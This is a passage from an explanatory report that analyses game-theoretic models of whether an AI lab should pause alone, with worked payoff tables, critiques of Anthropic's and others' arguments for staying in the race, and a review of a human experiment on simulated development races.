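The table's last column gives the restrained lab's expected payoff in units of B, the business that each lab keeps if no catastrophe happens. Those values were calculated for this report with the model's payoff formula and are not Gan's.

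| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the same limit binds all three | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved alone | Restrained lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – | 0.48 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 0.47 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 0.46 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 0.38 |

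If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the near halt that all three would choose together, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point reduction is a very large effect for one company. Part of this reduction comes from its rivals also slowing their research, from 50 to 35 percent. A rule that held all three labs to 0.06 percent would lower the chance to 6 percent, so one lab alone achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction.

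The restrained lab's payoff falls by 21 percent, from 0.48 to 0.38. The loss would be almost 30 percent if its rivals didn't change their speed in response. The lab still faces a 57 percent chance of losing everything, and almost all of that risk now comes from its rivals. Each rival's payoff rises from 0.48 to about 1.0, because the rival is now more likely both to avoid a catastrophe and to win the prize. Together, the two rivals gain roughly ten times what the restrained lab loses, not counting any effects on people outside the industry.

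If all three labs held back, each would expect 1.58. But if two held back and the third continued at 50 percent, the third would expect about 2.2. A lab choosing between the near halt and 50 percent does better at 50 percent, whether both its rivals race or both hold back. With Gan's numbers, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the near halt would not hold.

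### Why the first lab to stop achieves the least

When one lab in three holds back, it achieves about two fifths of the reduction in total hazard. This is more than a third because the lab removes nearly all of its own share and its rivals slow down a little. The figure of 27 percent is lower because it is based on the chance of at least one catastrophe. While two labs are still racing, one of them will sometimes cause a catastrophe even when the restrained lab has avoided one.

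Under Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 61 percent if one of the three labs stopped, to 39 percent if two did and to 6 percent if all three did, assuming that those still racing never adjusted their speed. A lab's restraint therefore reduces the risk more when others have already stopped.

This effect is weaker when the danger is smaller. In Gan's alternative calibration, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a near halt by one lab would lower the chance to about 18 or 19 percent if its rivals did not respond. That reduction is close to a third of what a common rule achieves.

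### Small cuts and large ones

A lab that cuts its research from 50 percent to 10 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points and loses about 1 percent of its expected payoff, which is within the rounding of Gan's published figures. If it cuts to 5 percent instead, the chance falls by 10 points and the lab loses between 3 and 4 percent. Cutting further, to a near halt, lowers the chance by only 8 more points but raises the lab's total loss to 21 percent.

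The first reductions in speed require little sacrifice because the lab was already at the speed that suited it best. One more month of delay would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to about 25.7 percent, which exactly offsets what the lab would lose by waiting and falling behind. Everyone else would get the same improvement in safety without giving anything up. A developer that did nothing because it could not sustain a long pause would therefore miss the reductions in danger that require the least sacrifice.

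In some situations, a lab loses a lot by holding back even slightly. With four labs in the race, or with a market that rewards a lead twice as strongly, the labs in Gan's model put the maximum of 95 percent into research and would go higher if they could. A lab constrained by such a limit starts losing as soon as it slows. The same is true when a short delay decides the whole outcome, as in Tan's race to deploy first. A lab about to release a finished model days before its rival may be in that position, although it could slow its research over the following year while losing little.

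A lab will see even a moderate slowdown as a small sacrifice only if it takes the danger as seriously as Gan's labs do, and outsiders cannot tell from a company's speed what its leaders believe.

### Whether rivals slow down or speed up

When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, which changes the value of a further head start in two ways. Each rival now has more to lose in a catastrophe, so a given improvement in its chances adds proportionally less to its payoff. But as long as its chance of winning is below one half, a month's head start also raises that chance by more than it did before.

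Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small cut if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is again the prize and N the number of labs. With a smaller prize, they speed up. For two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival slows down whatever the prize. For three labs the prize must be worth more than 3B, and for four it must be worth more than 8B.

Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize of 3B, sits exactly on the boundary, so rivals respond to a large cut but not to a very small one. When one lab nearly halts, each rival's chance of winning rises from 33 to about 49 percent, and the proportional gain from a month's head start falls from 2.5 to about 2.3 percent. The rivals then have less reason to hurry, so they drop to 35 percent research.

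If the prize were worth only as much as B, the response would reverse. As a rival's chance of winning rose from 33 to 40 percent, its gain from a month's head start would increase slightly, from 1.25 to 1.29 percent. The direction of the response therefore depends on Gan's assumption about the size of the prize.

Rivals in this model respond only to their changed chances of winning. They do not treat a competitor's pause as a warning or wait to see what that competitor does next. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two firms can change speed at any time, and one can pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster.

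Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expects a worse reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He declined to name them and offered no evidence about particular rivals that an outsider could check. He also wrote that the situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, but his description of these companies fits it rather well, because a player in that game also treats a rival's restraint as an opportunity. Karnofsky was defending Anthropic's decision to drop what many people had understood as a promise to pause alone if necessary.

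### Whether a careful developer should stay in the race

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says that if others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

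The argument assumes that others would fill the gap left by a careful lab, and that the lab does more good by making the field safer than harm by adding another competitor. Gan's formulas give a rough way to weigh these considerations, leaving aside for now any influence the lab has on others.

Suppose each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard at a given speed. When three equally dangerous labs race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one leaves and nobody replaces it, the other two slow to about 35 percent research and the chance falls to about 56 percent. If an equally dangerous newcomer replaces it, the chance returns to 75 percent. Gan's main version instead assumes that two labs together pose as much danger as three at the same speed. In that version, if one lab leaves and nobody replaces it, the other two slow to 11 percent and the chance is 53 percent.

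Now suppose the lab that might leave is safer than the others but keeps up with them. The table, also calculated for this report, shows how likely a replacement would have to be for staying to be better for the world.

| How dangerous the careful lab is | Chance of catastrophe if it stays | Staying is better if the chance of a replacement is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less dangerous than its rivals | 74% | 94% |
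| Half as dangerous | 69% | 66% |
| Not dangerous at all | 60% | 23% |

Even a perfectly safe lab makes a catastrophe more likely by staying in the race if no other company would have replaced it, because its two rivals hurry to beat it. A lab that is only slightly more careful than its rivals must be almost certain that another company would replace it to justify staying. The case for staying is strongest for a lab that is much safer than its replacement would be.

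The likelihood of a replacement is a matter of judgment. The rising cost of training makes it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier, but a company already close behind could move up. Existing rivals might also hire the departing lab's engineers and win its customers, gaining more money for research. Gan's model leaves this out because in it each lab's computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens to the others. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among fewer firms leads to more spending on safety.

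### What a careful lab can do from inside

A lab could still justify staying in the race if it made its rivals safer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the danger of AI taking power from humans, gave this reason for joining the company. He argued that frontier companies are unusually well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support suitable regulation. He thought the value of such actions outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. When he imagined the field with and without the company, he wrote, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case."

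Carlsmith's comparison is an honest report of his intuition, and he said he was less sure of it than he would like. He also wrote that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He planned to accept shares in the company and acknowledged that they could bias his judgment. He may still be right, but his comparison does not measure what Anthropic's presence has changed.

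A developer can also influence its rivals when it loosens its rules. After Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, the research centre GovAI expected the change to affect what other companies did next. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI hoped that they would copy the new risk reports, but worried that some would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

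The claim that a lab can influence rivals and governments is in some tension with the claim that a pause would be futile. If they watch a lab closely enough to adopt its safety practices, they might also take notice when it pauses. Karnofsky grants that a lone pause could be a credible sign of danger in some circumstances. But he argues that a leader has more standing to propose a joint slowdown than a company that has fallen behind, so a lab that pauses too early might weaken the case for a slowdown.

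In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said he would stop if there were concrete signs that an AI able to cause unlimited harm wanted to do so. If the AI's intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a public halt would lead governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and carry on. He called this "an inherently difficult political judgement".

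One critic replied to Karnofsky's post that political support for a slowdown depends partly on the companies themselves. On this view, Anthropic's leaders could help build that support by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. They could do that without pausing first, so the disadvantages of pausing alone are no reason for them to stay silent.

### An argument open to every developer

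Any lab can say that it must keep building AGI because its rivals are less careful. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a forum post critical of the attempt to build AGI, lists this among the arguments that might make the attempt more reasonable. The labs' public statements leave each of them free to make this argument. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's aim of building "safe and beneficial AGI" and Google DeepMind's "holistic approach to responsibility and safety".

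Only one of three labs can be the most careful. If each keeps developing AI because it distrusts the other two, each also gives the others their reason to continue. An outsider who cannot tell the labs apart should give each lab's claim to be the most careful at most a one in three chance of being true. A lab knows more about its own safeguards than an outsider does, but it knows less about its rivals' safeguards than about its own, and it has a strong interest in a flattering comparison.

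All three companies could still be right that a fourth is more reckless than any of them. Each would then have a reason not to leave, but the chance of catastrophe would stay at 75 percent if they kept racing as before. Fear of a reckless replacement gives a lab a reason to stay near the frontier, but it doesn't determine how fast the lab should go. In Gan's model, a lab that halved its research would finish only about four months behind its rivals, and it would still be training advanced systems and able to study them.

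## When a rival would slow down too

Labs in Gan's model choose a pace and keep to it, so none can stop in response to a rival stopping. In two papers, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down, pause and resume whenever they like. Both papers find conditions under which holding back benefits a firm that cares only about profit, because its rival then holds back too.

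### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped still earns money, though less as its rival advances. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is considering another month of development. The month would raise all of its future profits by some percentage, but it might also cause a disaster that wipes them out. If the gain is 3 percent, the month is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is 2 percent but not when it is 4 percent. The discount rate makes no difference, because a higher rate shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

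Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to define a stopping point, τR. It is the earliest moment at which two firms that are level with each other satisfy

∂ log π/∂t ≤ λ,

where π is a firm's profit, t is its own technology and λ is the hazard. The left-hand side is the proportional gain from developing further while the rival's technology stays frozen. A firm could not hope for better conditions than a frozen rival, and at τR even those conditions do not justify the danger.

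Suppose both firms reach τR and one of them stops. The other sees this immediately and stops too, because it has no reason to go on once its rival is frozen. The first firm can predict this. If it stops, the danger ends and the two firms stay level. If it continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is, which is still worse than stopping. So neither firm goes past τR. The argument extends to any number of firms, because the last one left would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

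A firm that stops before τR gets a different response, because its rival still gains by continuing. In one of the paper's examples, each year of development increases the prize by 30 percent, and a firm that is one year ahead takes 73 percent of the market. While the firms are level, further development raises profit at a rate of 80 percent a year, with 30 points from the larger prize and 50 from a larger share of it. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by about half each year. Both firms stop when it reaches 80 percent, after roughly three and a half years.

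If one firm stopped at the very beginning instead, its rival would continue for only 1.9 years, because a leader has less and less of the market left to win. The chance of disaster would be 44 percent, compared with 78 percent if both firms continued to the stopping point. But the firm that stopped early would expect to earn about 70 percent less, whereas stopping alone at τR would cost it nothing.

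Knowing that the race would end is also little comfort when the chance of disaster is 78 percent. If the firms always split the market equally, they would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Rivalry over market share accounts for the rest of the 78 percent. Fudenberg and Koh chose these values to draw a graph, and nobody has estimated them for real AI companies.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

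The proof requires the rival to see immediately that the other firm has stopped. In a second version of the model, the rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing AI.

In a two-firm example, a year of development raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. The hazard of disaster is constant at 60 percent a year, and the discount rate is 30 percent. Stopping together is worth 3.3 times current annual profit to each firm, and racing until disaster is worth 1.5 times. If a firm takes a year on average to learn that its rival has stopped, the expected value is 2.0 times current annual profit for the firm that stops first and 3.1 times for the firm that stops second.

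Stopping first is better than racing forever, so a firm should stop first if it is sure its rival otherwise never will. But each firm would rather stop second. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which holding out hurts both sides and each hopes the other will give in. Holding out can take the firms past τR. If news takes only a month to arrive, the advantage of stopping second shrinks from 1.1 to 0.2, and both firms lose about 0.1 for each month they both delay, so neither has much reason to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay in news.

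Very slow news has a worse effect. A lone stop beats perpetual racing only if news arrives at a rate above

rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the discount rate, α is the gain from a firm's own development and β is the loss from its rival's. In this example the rate is 0.43 a year, which corresponds to an average delay of 2.3 years. If the delay is longer and each firm expects the other to race, neither has a reason to stop, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. With the higher hazard and lower discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use in their own illustration, the delay would have to exceed 15 years. Slow news alone therefore looks like a weak explanation for why AI companies keep going, at least if they see the danger as these firms do.

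### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will carry on no matter what it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type". Suppose each firm in the last example thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Two willing firms could still both stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof, or one could stop first and hope the other follows when the news arrives.

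The table uses the paper's formulas to compare these options with their alternatives. Instead of stopping at the agreed date, a firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped, and instead of going first, it can race forever.

| Average delay before news arrives | Stop at the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.35 | 2.31 | 1.13 | 1.54 |
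| 2 years | 2.35 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.54 |
| 1 year | 2.35 | 2.47 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| 3 months | 2.35 | 2.57 | 2.02 | 1.54 |

With a delay of four years, a firm does slightly better by stopping at the agreed date than by waiting for proof, so the agreement can hold. With a delay of two years, waiting is better, because a firm that waits loses less when proof comes sooner and avoids the risk of stopping when its rival never will. The agreement then can't hold, and stopping first isn't worthwhile yet either, so both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With a delay of one year, stopping first becomes just worthwhile, because a willing rival follows sooner.

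Faster detection can therefore do harm before it does good. With these numbers, it does harm when each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to slow down is between about 57 and 70 percent. With the values in the paper's illustration, where the hazard is 100 percent a year, the range is about 7 to 12 percent. The range is lower because firms that expect almost certain ruin will risk slowing down even when they think their rival is unlikely to do the same.

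For a given delay, Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When news takes two years to arrive, the firms always race if trust is below 64 percent. Between 64 and 90 percent, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 90 percent, racing forever becomes less likely, but two willing firms that trust each other at 95 percent could still do so up to about a fifth of the time.

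The same limit applies to the 60 percent firms in the table. When news takes a year, the theory guarantees only that two willing firms will race forever at most 87 percent of the time. When it takes three months, that figure falls to 13 percent. If one firm really is unwilling, the disaster comes even if the other has stopped.

An irreversible stop at least leaves no doubt about whether the firm will start again. Credible commitments also matter in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, even though its firms don't watch each other's progress. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company that can resume training next week can't make such a commitment as easily.

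### Speed that firms can adjust

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-maximising firms would do this without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, advances at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

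Firm i earns a profit of

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The model requires α to be larger than β, so profits grow when both firms advance together. Suppose that α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 10 − 6 = 4 percent a year.

A firm following the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two equally capable firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it at speed g. If they are already a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to close the gap while the leader decides whether to wait. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses while the laggard races, but here that can be a step toward joint restraint. The laggard's speed adds no danger because only the leader's capability matters.

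If g is 0.5, pacing firms advance at half speed and their profits grow by 2 percent a year. Racing adds another 2 points of growth but exposes both firms to the hazard. The firms therefore prefer joint racing when the hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 2 percent a year.

Joint pacing cannot last below this cutoff, because either firm could start racing and get at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival did.

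The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 5 percent a year. It comes from considering a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader drops to half speed at the threshold, it removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but its own profit growth falls by 5 percentage points and its rival gains ground. When the hazard is above 5 percent, a short spell at half speed is still worthwhile for the leader, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

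The table assumes a discount rate of 10 percent and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Values are again in multiples of current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Joint racing | Joint pacing | Strategy in equilibrium | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing | 10% |
| 3% | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing | 26% |
| 6% | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing | 45% |

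At 1 percent a year, the firms race even though disaster is eventually certain, because they count only their own profits and faster growth outweighs the danger over the period that matters to them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took some account of society's losses.

At a 3 percent hazard, both firms would prefer pacing, but they could end up either both pacing or both racing, as in the assurance game. They can support pacing with a threat that if either firm races, both will race forever after. The threat is believable because, at this hazard, a firm's best response to a rival that always races is to race too.

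If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 2 and 5 percent to 1 and 2.5 percent.

### What a leader risks by slowing first

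One of the paper's examples compares how a leader fares against two different rivals. The leader, slightly ahead and at the safety threshold, slows to the threshold's speed while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader, having lost its advantage, resumes racing too. Its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start.

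If the rival also slows down, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, a gain of 7 percent. The leader should therefore be willing to slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival joining in is above 17 percent. A firm that stops permanently cannot run this kind of trial. The loss if the rival doesn't join in is small only because the leader can tell when its rival has drawn level and can immediately return to full speed.

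The firms also have limited time to start slowing down. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent and both firms have already passed the threshold. To return to safety, they would have to pause while safety research caught up, earning no growth and remaining exposed to the hazard. With the values in the table, they would accept a joint pause of up to 2.6 years. If they are more than 1.3 years of full-speed development above the threshold, the pause would have to be longer than 2.6 years, and both would rather keep racing. At a hazard of 6 percent, they would accept a pause of nearly seven years.

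Real companies have no agreed measure of how far capabilities are ahead of safety. Two firms could both intend to follow the pacing strategy and still disagree about whether to pause, race or keep to half speed.

### Hidden models and the temptation to cheat

AI companies can use models internally before they release them. In a further version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's capabilities stay hidden until deployment, when they also begin to affect profits and danger. A firm that cheats on a pacing arrangement can then race in secret until it releases the first AI model it developed at the faster pace.

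If g is 0.5 and the rival takes a year to find out, the cheat is half a year ahead by then. The rival starts racing as well, but it cannot go faster than the cheat, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag gives the cheat a larger lead and more time to earn extra profit before the rival's response takes effect.

With a hazard of 3 percent, joint pacing is worth 12.5 to each firm. Cheating is worth 11.1 if the rival sees it at once, 11.4 with a one-year lag and 12.6 with a five-year lag, so joint pacing can last with any lag up to 4.8 years. The limit falls to 2.2 years at a hazard of 2.5 percent and to five months at 2.1 percent. If a lab held its models back for six months, joint pacing would therefore still be sustainable for two firms that saw a hazard of 3 percent, but not if they saw one of 2.1 percent. Above the upper cutoff of 5 percent, joint pacing can last with any lag.

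Firms in the middle range could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator. In this model, learning of a rival's progress sooner never makes pacing harder to sustain, because neither firm doubts that the other would rather pace than race. *Racing to Ruin* includes such doubts, which is why faster news is harmful there.

Learning how advanced a rival is can also intensify a race. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that firms may cut corners on safety to win if they discover that they are close, but may compete less if they discover a wide gap. Revealing capabilities makes a disaster more likely only if a small lead has a large effect on who wins. Fudenberg and Koh's models leave out such discoveries, since the firms start level or already know how far apart they are.

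### What the models leave out

The more rivals a firm has, the less likely it is that all of them will slow down when it does. If a firm has three rivals, each 80 percent likely to follow it independently of the others, the chance that all three will is only about 51 percent. In both papers, the danger remains if even one firm keeps going far enough.

The stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where systems already built stay dangerous. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, so the firms are sure to stop only once the proportional gain from development falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard λ is growing. In the example with a stopping point at three and a half years, that ratio never exceeds 40 percent a year, while the gain for two level firms stays at 80 percent,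 so the race is no longer guaranteed to end.

In both models, profits change smoothly as one firm pulls ahead, and a firm that holds back stays in business. This reasonably describes competition over the next release, but it fits less well if, as Tan assumes, one more step would give the winner nearly everything. A rival close to that step would have far more to gain by ignoring a pause.

Neither model includes investors. In both, a firm that pauses keeps earning, never has to raise money and doesn't lose staff, which makes restraint look easier than it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also treats development as free, so a pause saves nothing, whereas a real lab would save the cost of its next training run. This makes restraint look harder than it is. For a company that depends on investors who are paying for future growth, leaving out investors probably matters more than leaving out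 development costs.

### When firms disagree about the danger

Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. The estimates Gan collects of the chance of catastrophe range from 5 to 75 percent, though they cover different events and periods. Spread over ten years of racing, a 10 percent chance of disaster is about 1 percent a year, a 25 percent chance is about 3 percent, and a 75 percent chance is about 14 percent. The 2 percent cutoff in the pacing example is well inside this annual range.

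Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 3 percent a year and the other believes it is 1 percent. The worried firm wants joint pacing, but the optimist prefers joint racing. The optimist can go at full speed and get a result it considers at least as good as joint racing, whatever the worried firm does. Joint pacing therefore fails even if the worried firm is right. The outcome depends on the lower estimate, so making the worried firm more worried doesn't help.

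*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues more hopefully that the leaders of most Western labs already take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be stable. It reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "definitely non-zero". In the post's model, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to make the race an assurance game if losing control is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

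The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can lose only their own profits, so the same 10 percent, spread over a decade, is too low for pacing in the example above. An estimate of "not zero" is consistent with either model's prediction.

Disagreement about the hazard also changes what a worried firm should do in *Racing to Ruin*. In the earlier example, both firms stop after about three and a half years. If one of them instead believes the hazard is only half as high, that optimist's own stopping point is 5.2 years. If the worried firm stops at three and a half, the optimist continues for another 11 months and ends up with 72 percent of the market.

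With a discount rate of 10 percent, the worried firm expects stopping alone at three and a half years to be worth 2.6 times its current annual profit. Keeping up with the optimist until 5.2 years would be worth 2.9 times that profit, and a joint stop at three and a half years would be worth 10 times. The worried firm therefore does better by continuing to race than by stopping alone. It thinks the danger is already too high, but its own progress adds nothing to the hazard as long as its rival is going just as fast.

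A rival that sincerely believes the danger is small looks to the worried firm much like one that would never stop. Better monitoring would show what the rival was doing but would not make it willing to stop too. Evidence about the danger could, if it raised the rival's estimate far enough. A costly stop by the worried firm might itself count as evidence, particularly if the firm published the test results that led to it. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers can show how strong that effect would be, because the firms in them have nothing left to learn about the danger.

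## How people and language models behave in simulated development races

The previous sections covered models of what a developer should do to maximize its expected payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people choose in a race by paying online participants to run imaginary companies.

Each volunteer competed against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it should last nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they were level. In each round, the players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe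 and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who came second kept their points however often they had chosen Unsafe.

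The table shows average earnings in points, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often the volunteers chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Volunteers' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
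| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. When it is 60 or 90 percent, players who must choose once for the whole race are in an assurance game. None of the three versions is a prisoner's dilemma.

But the volunteers could change their choice every round, which created a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round gave a lead of half a step, enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 60 percent maximum, that raised the average payoff from 59 points to about 103.

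### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research, and 340 of them finished the race. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread within them) of only 0.03. People in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, with a d of about 0.3 against each of the other groups, but the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with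 23 and 43 percent in the other two, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

If both players always choose Unsafe and one switches to Safe for the whole race, that player earns 21.8 points less when the maximum risk is 60 percent but only 1.4 points less when it is 90 percent. The volunteers chose Unsafe equally often in both groups, so the much smaller loss at 90 percent did not make them more careful. They may not have worked out these figures, or they may have wanted to win for its own sake.

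When the risk of a setback was 90 percent, winning was hardly worth it. If one player always chose Unsafe and the other started with Safe and then copied the first player's choices, the first would win but expect only 11.8 points because of that risk, while the second would lose and keep 16.6.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. When imitation is fairly strong, the model's players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time in the three groups, which is very different from what people did. The model fit people's choices best when imitation was so weak that players would prefer a strategy earning 50 more points only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This fit is stronger evidence that people's choices were noisy than that the model explains them.

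### Copying a rival

The clearest pattern was that volunteers copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. For example, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival chose Safe would choose it about 70 percent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe.

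A second analysis, which allowed for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, found a weaker effect. For players whose own last choice was Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The closest equivalent analysis without that allowance gave 1.9. But the researchers matched players at random, so the two players in a pair had little reason to be alike before they met. Some of the tendency attributed to each pair could therefore come from players copying each other earlier.

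A player who copies an Unsafe choice may just be protecting their chance of the prize, since a half-step lead decides the race. Public goods games are a better test of whether people cooperate because others do. In a typical version, four people each receive 20 units of money and decide how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each unit returns only 0.4 to the person who gives it, so each person earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. Yet all four would earn more if everyone gave than if no one did.

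Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 repetitions of a well-known public goods experiment, with more than 7,000 individual observations. The most common pattern was to give more when others gave more. Many people gave nothing, and very few gave generously regardless of what others did. This is much firmer evidence of conditional cooperation than the race provides. Many people with their own money at stake act like an executive who says he would slow down if his rivals did. However, a public goods game offers no prize for getting ahead of the others.

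### Falling behind

The paper's title makes a stronger claim about falling behind than its data support. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Being behind is linked to choosing Unsafe only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on the players' last moves. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as one who was level. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower for players who were behind.

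The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the result needs a new test. They also didn't assign positions at random. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so people who like to choose Unsafe tend to end up in front, which could hide an effect of being behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from players' preference for Unsafe.

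Taste for risk does not explain the pattern. Before the race, each volunteer picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. One gamble is a rough measure of how cautious someone is, but the result fits the idea that a cautious person can take risks when a rival is pulling ahead. A company that appoints a careful chief executive may not get careful decisions once it starts to fall behind.

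### Language models in the same race

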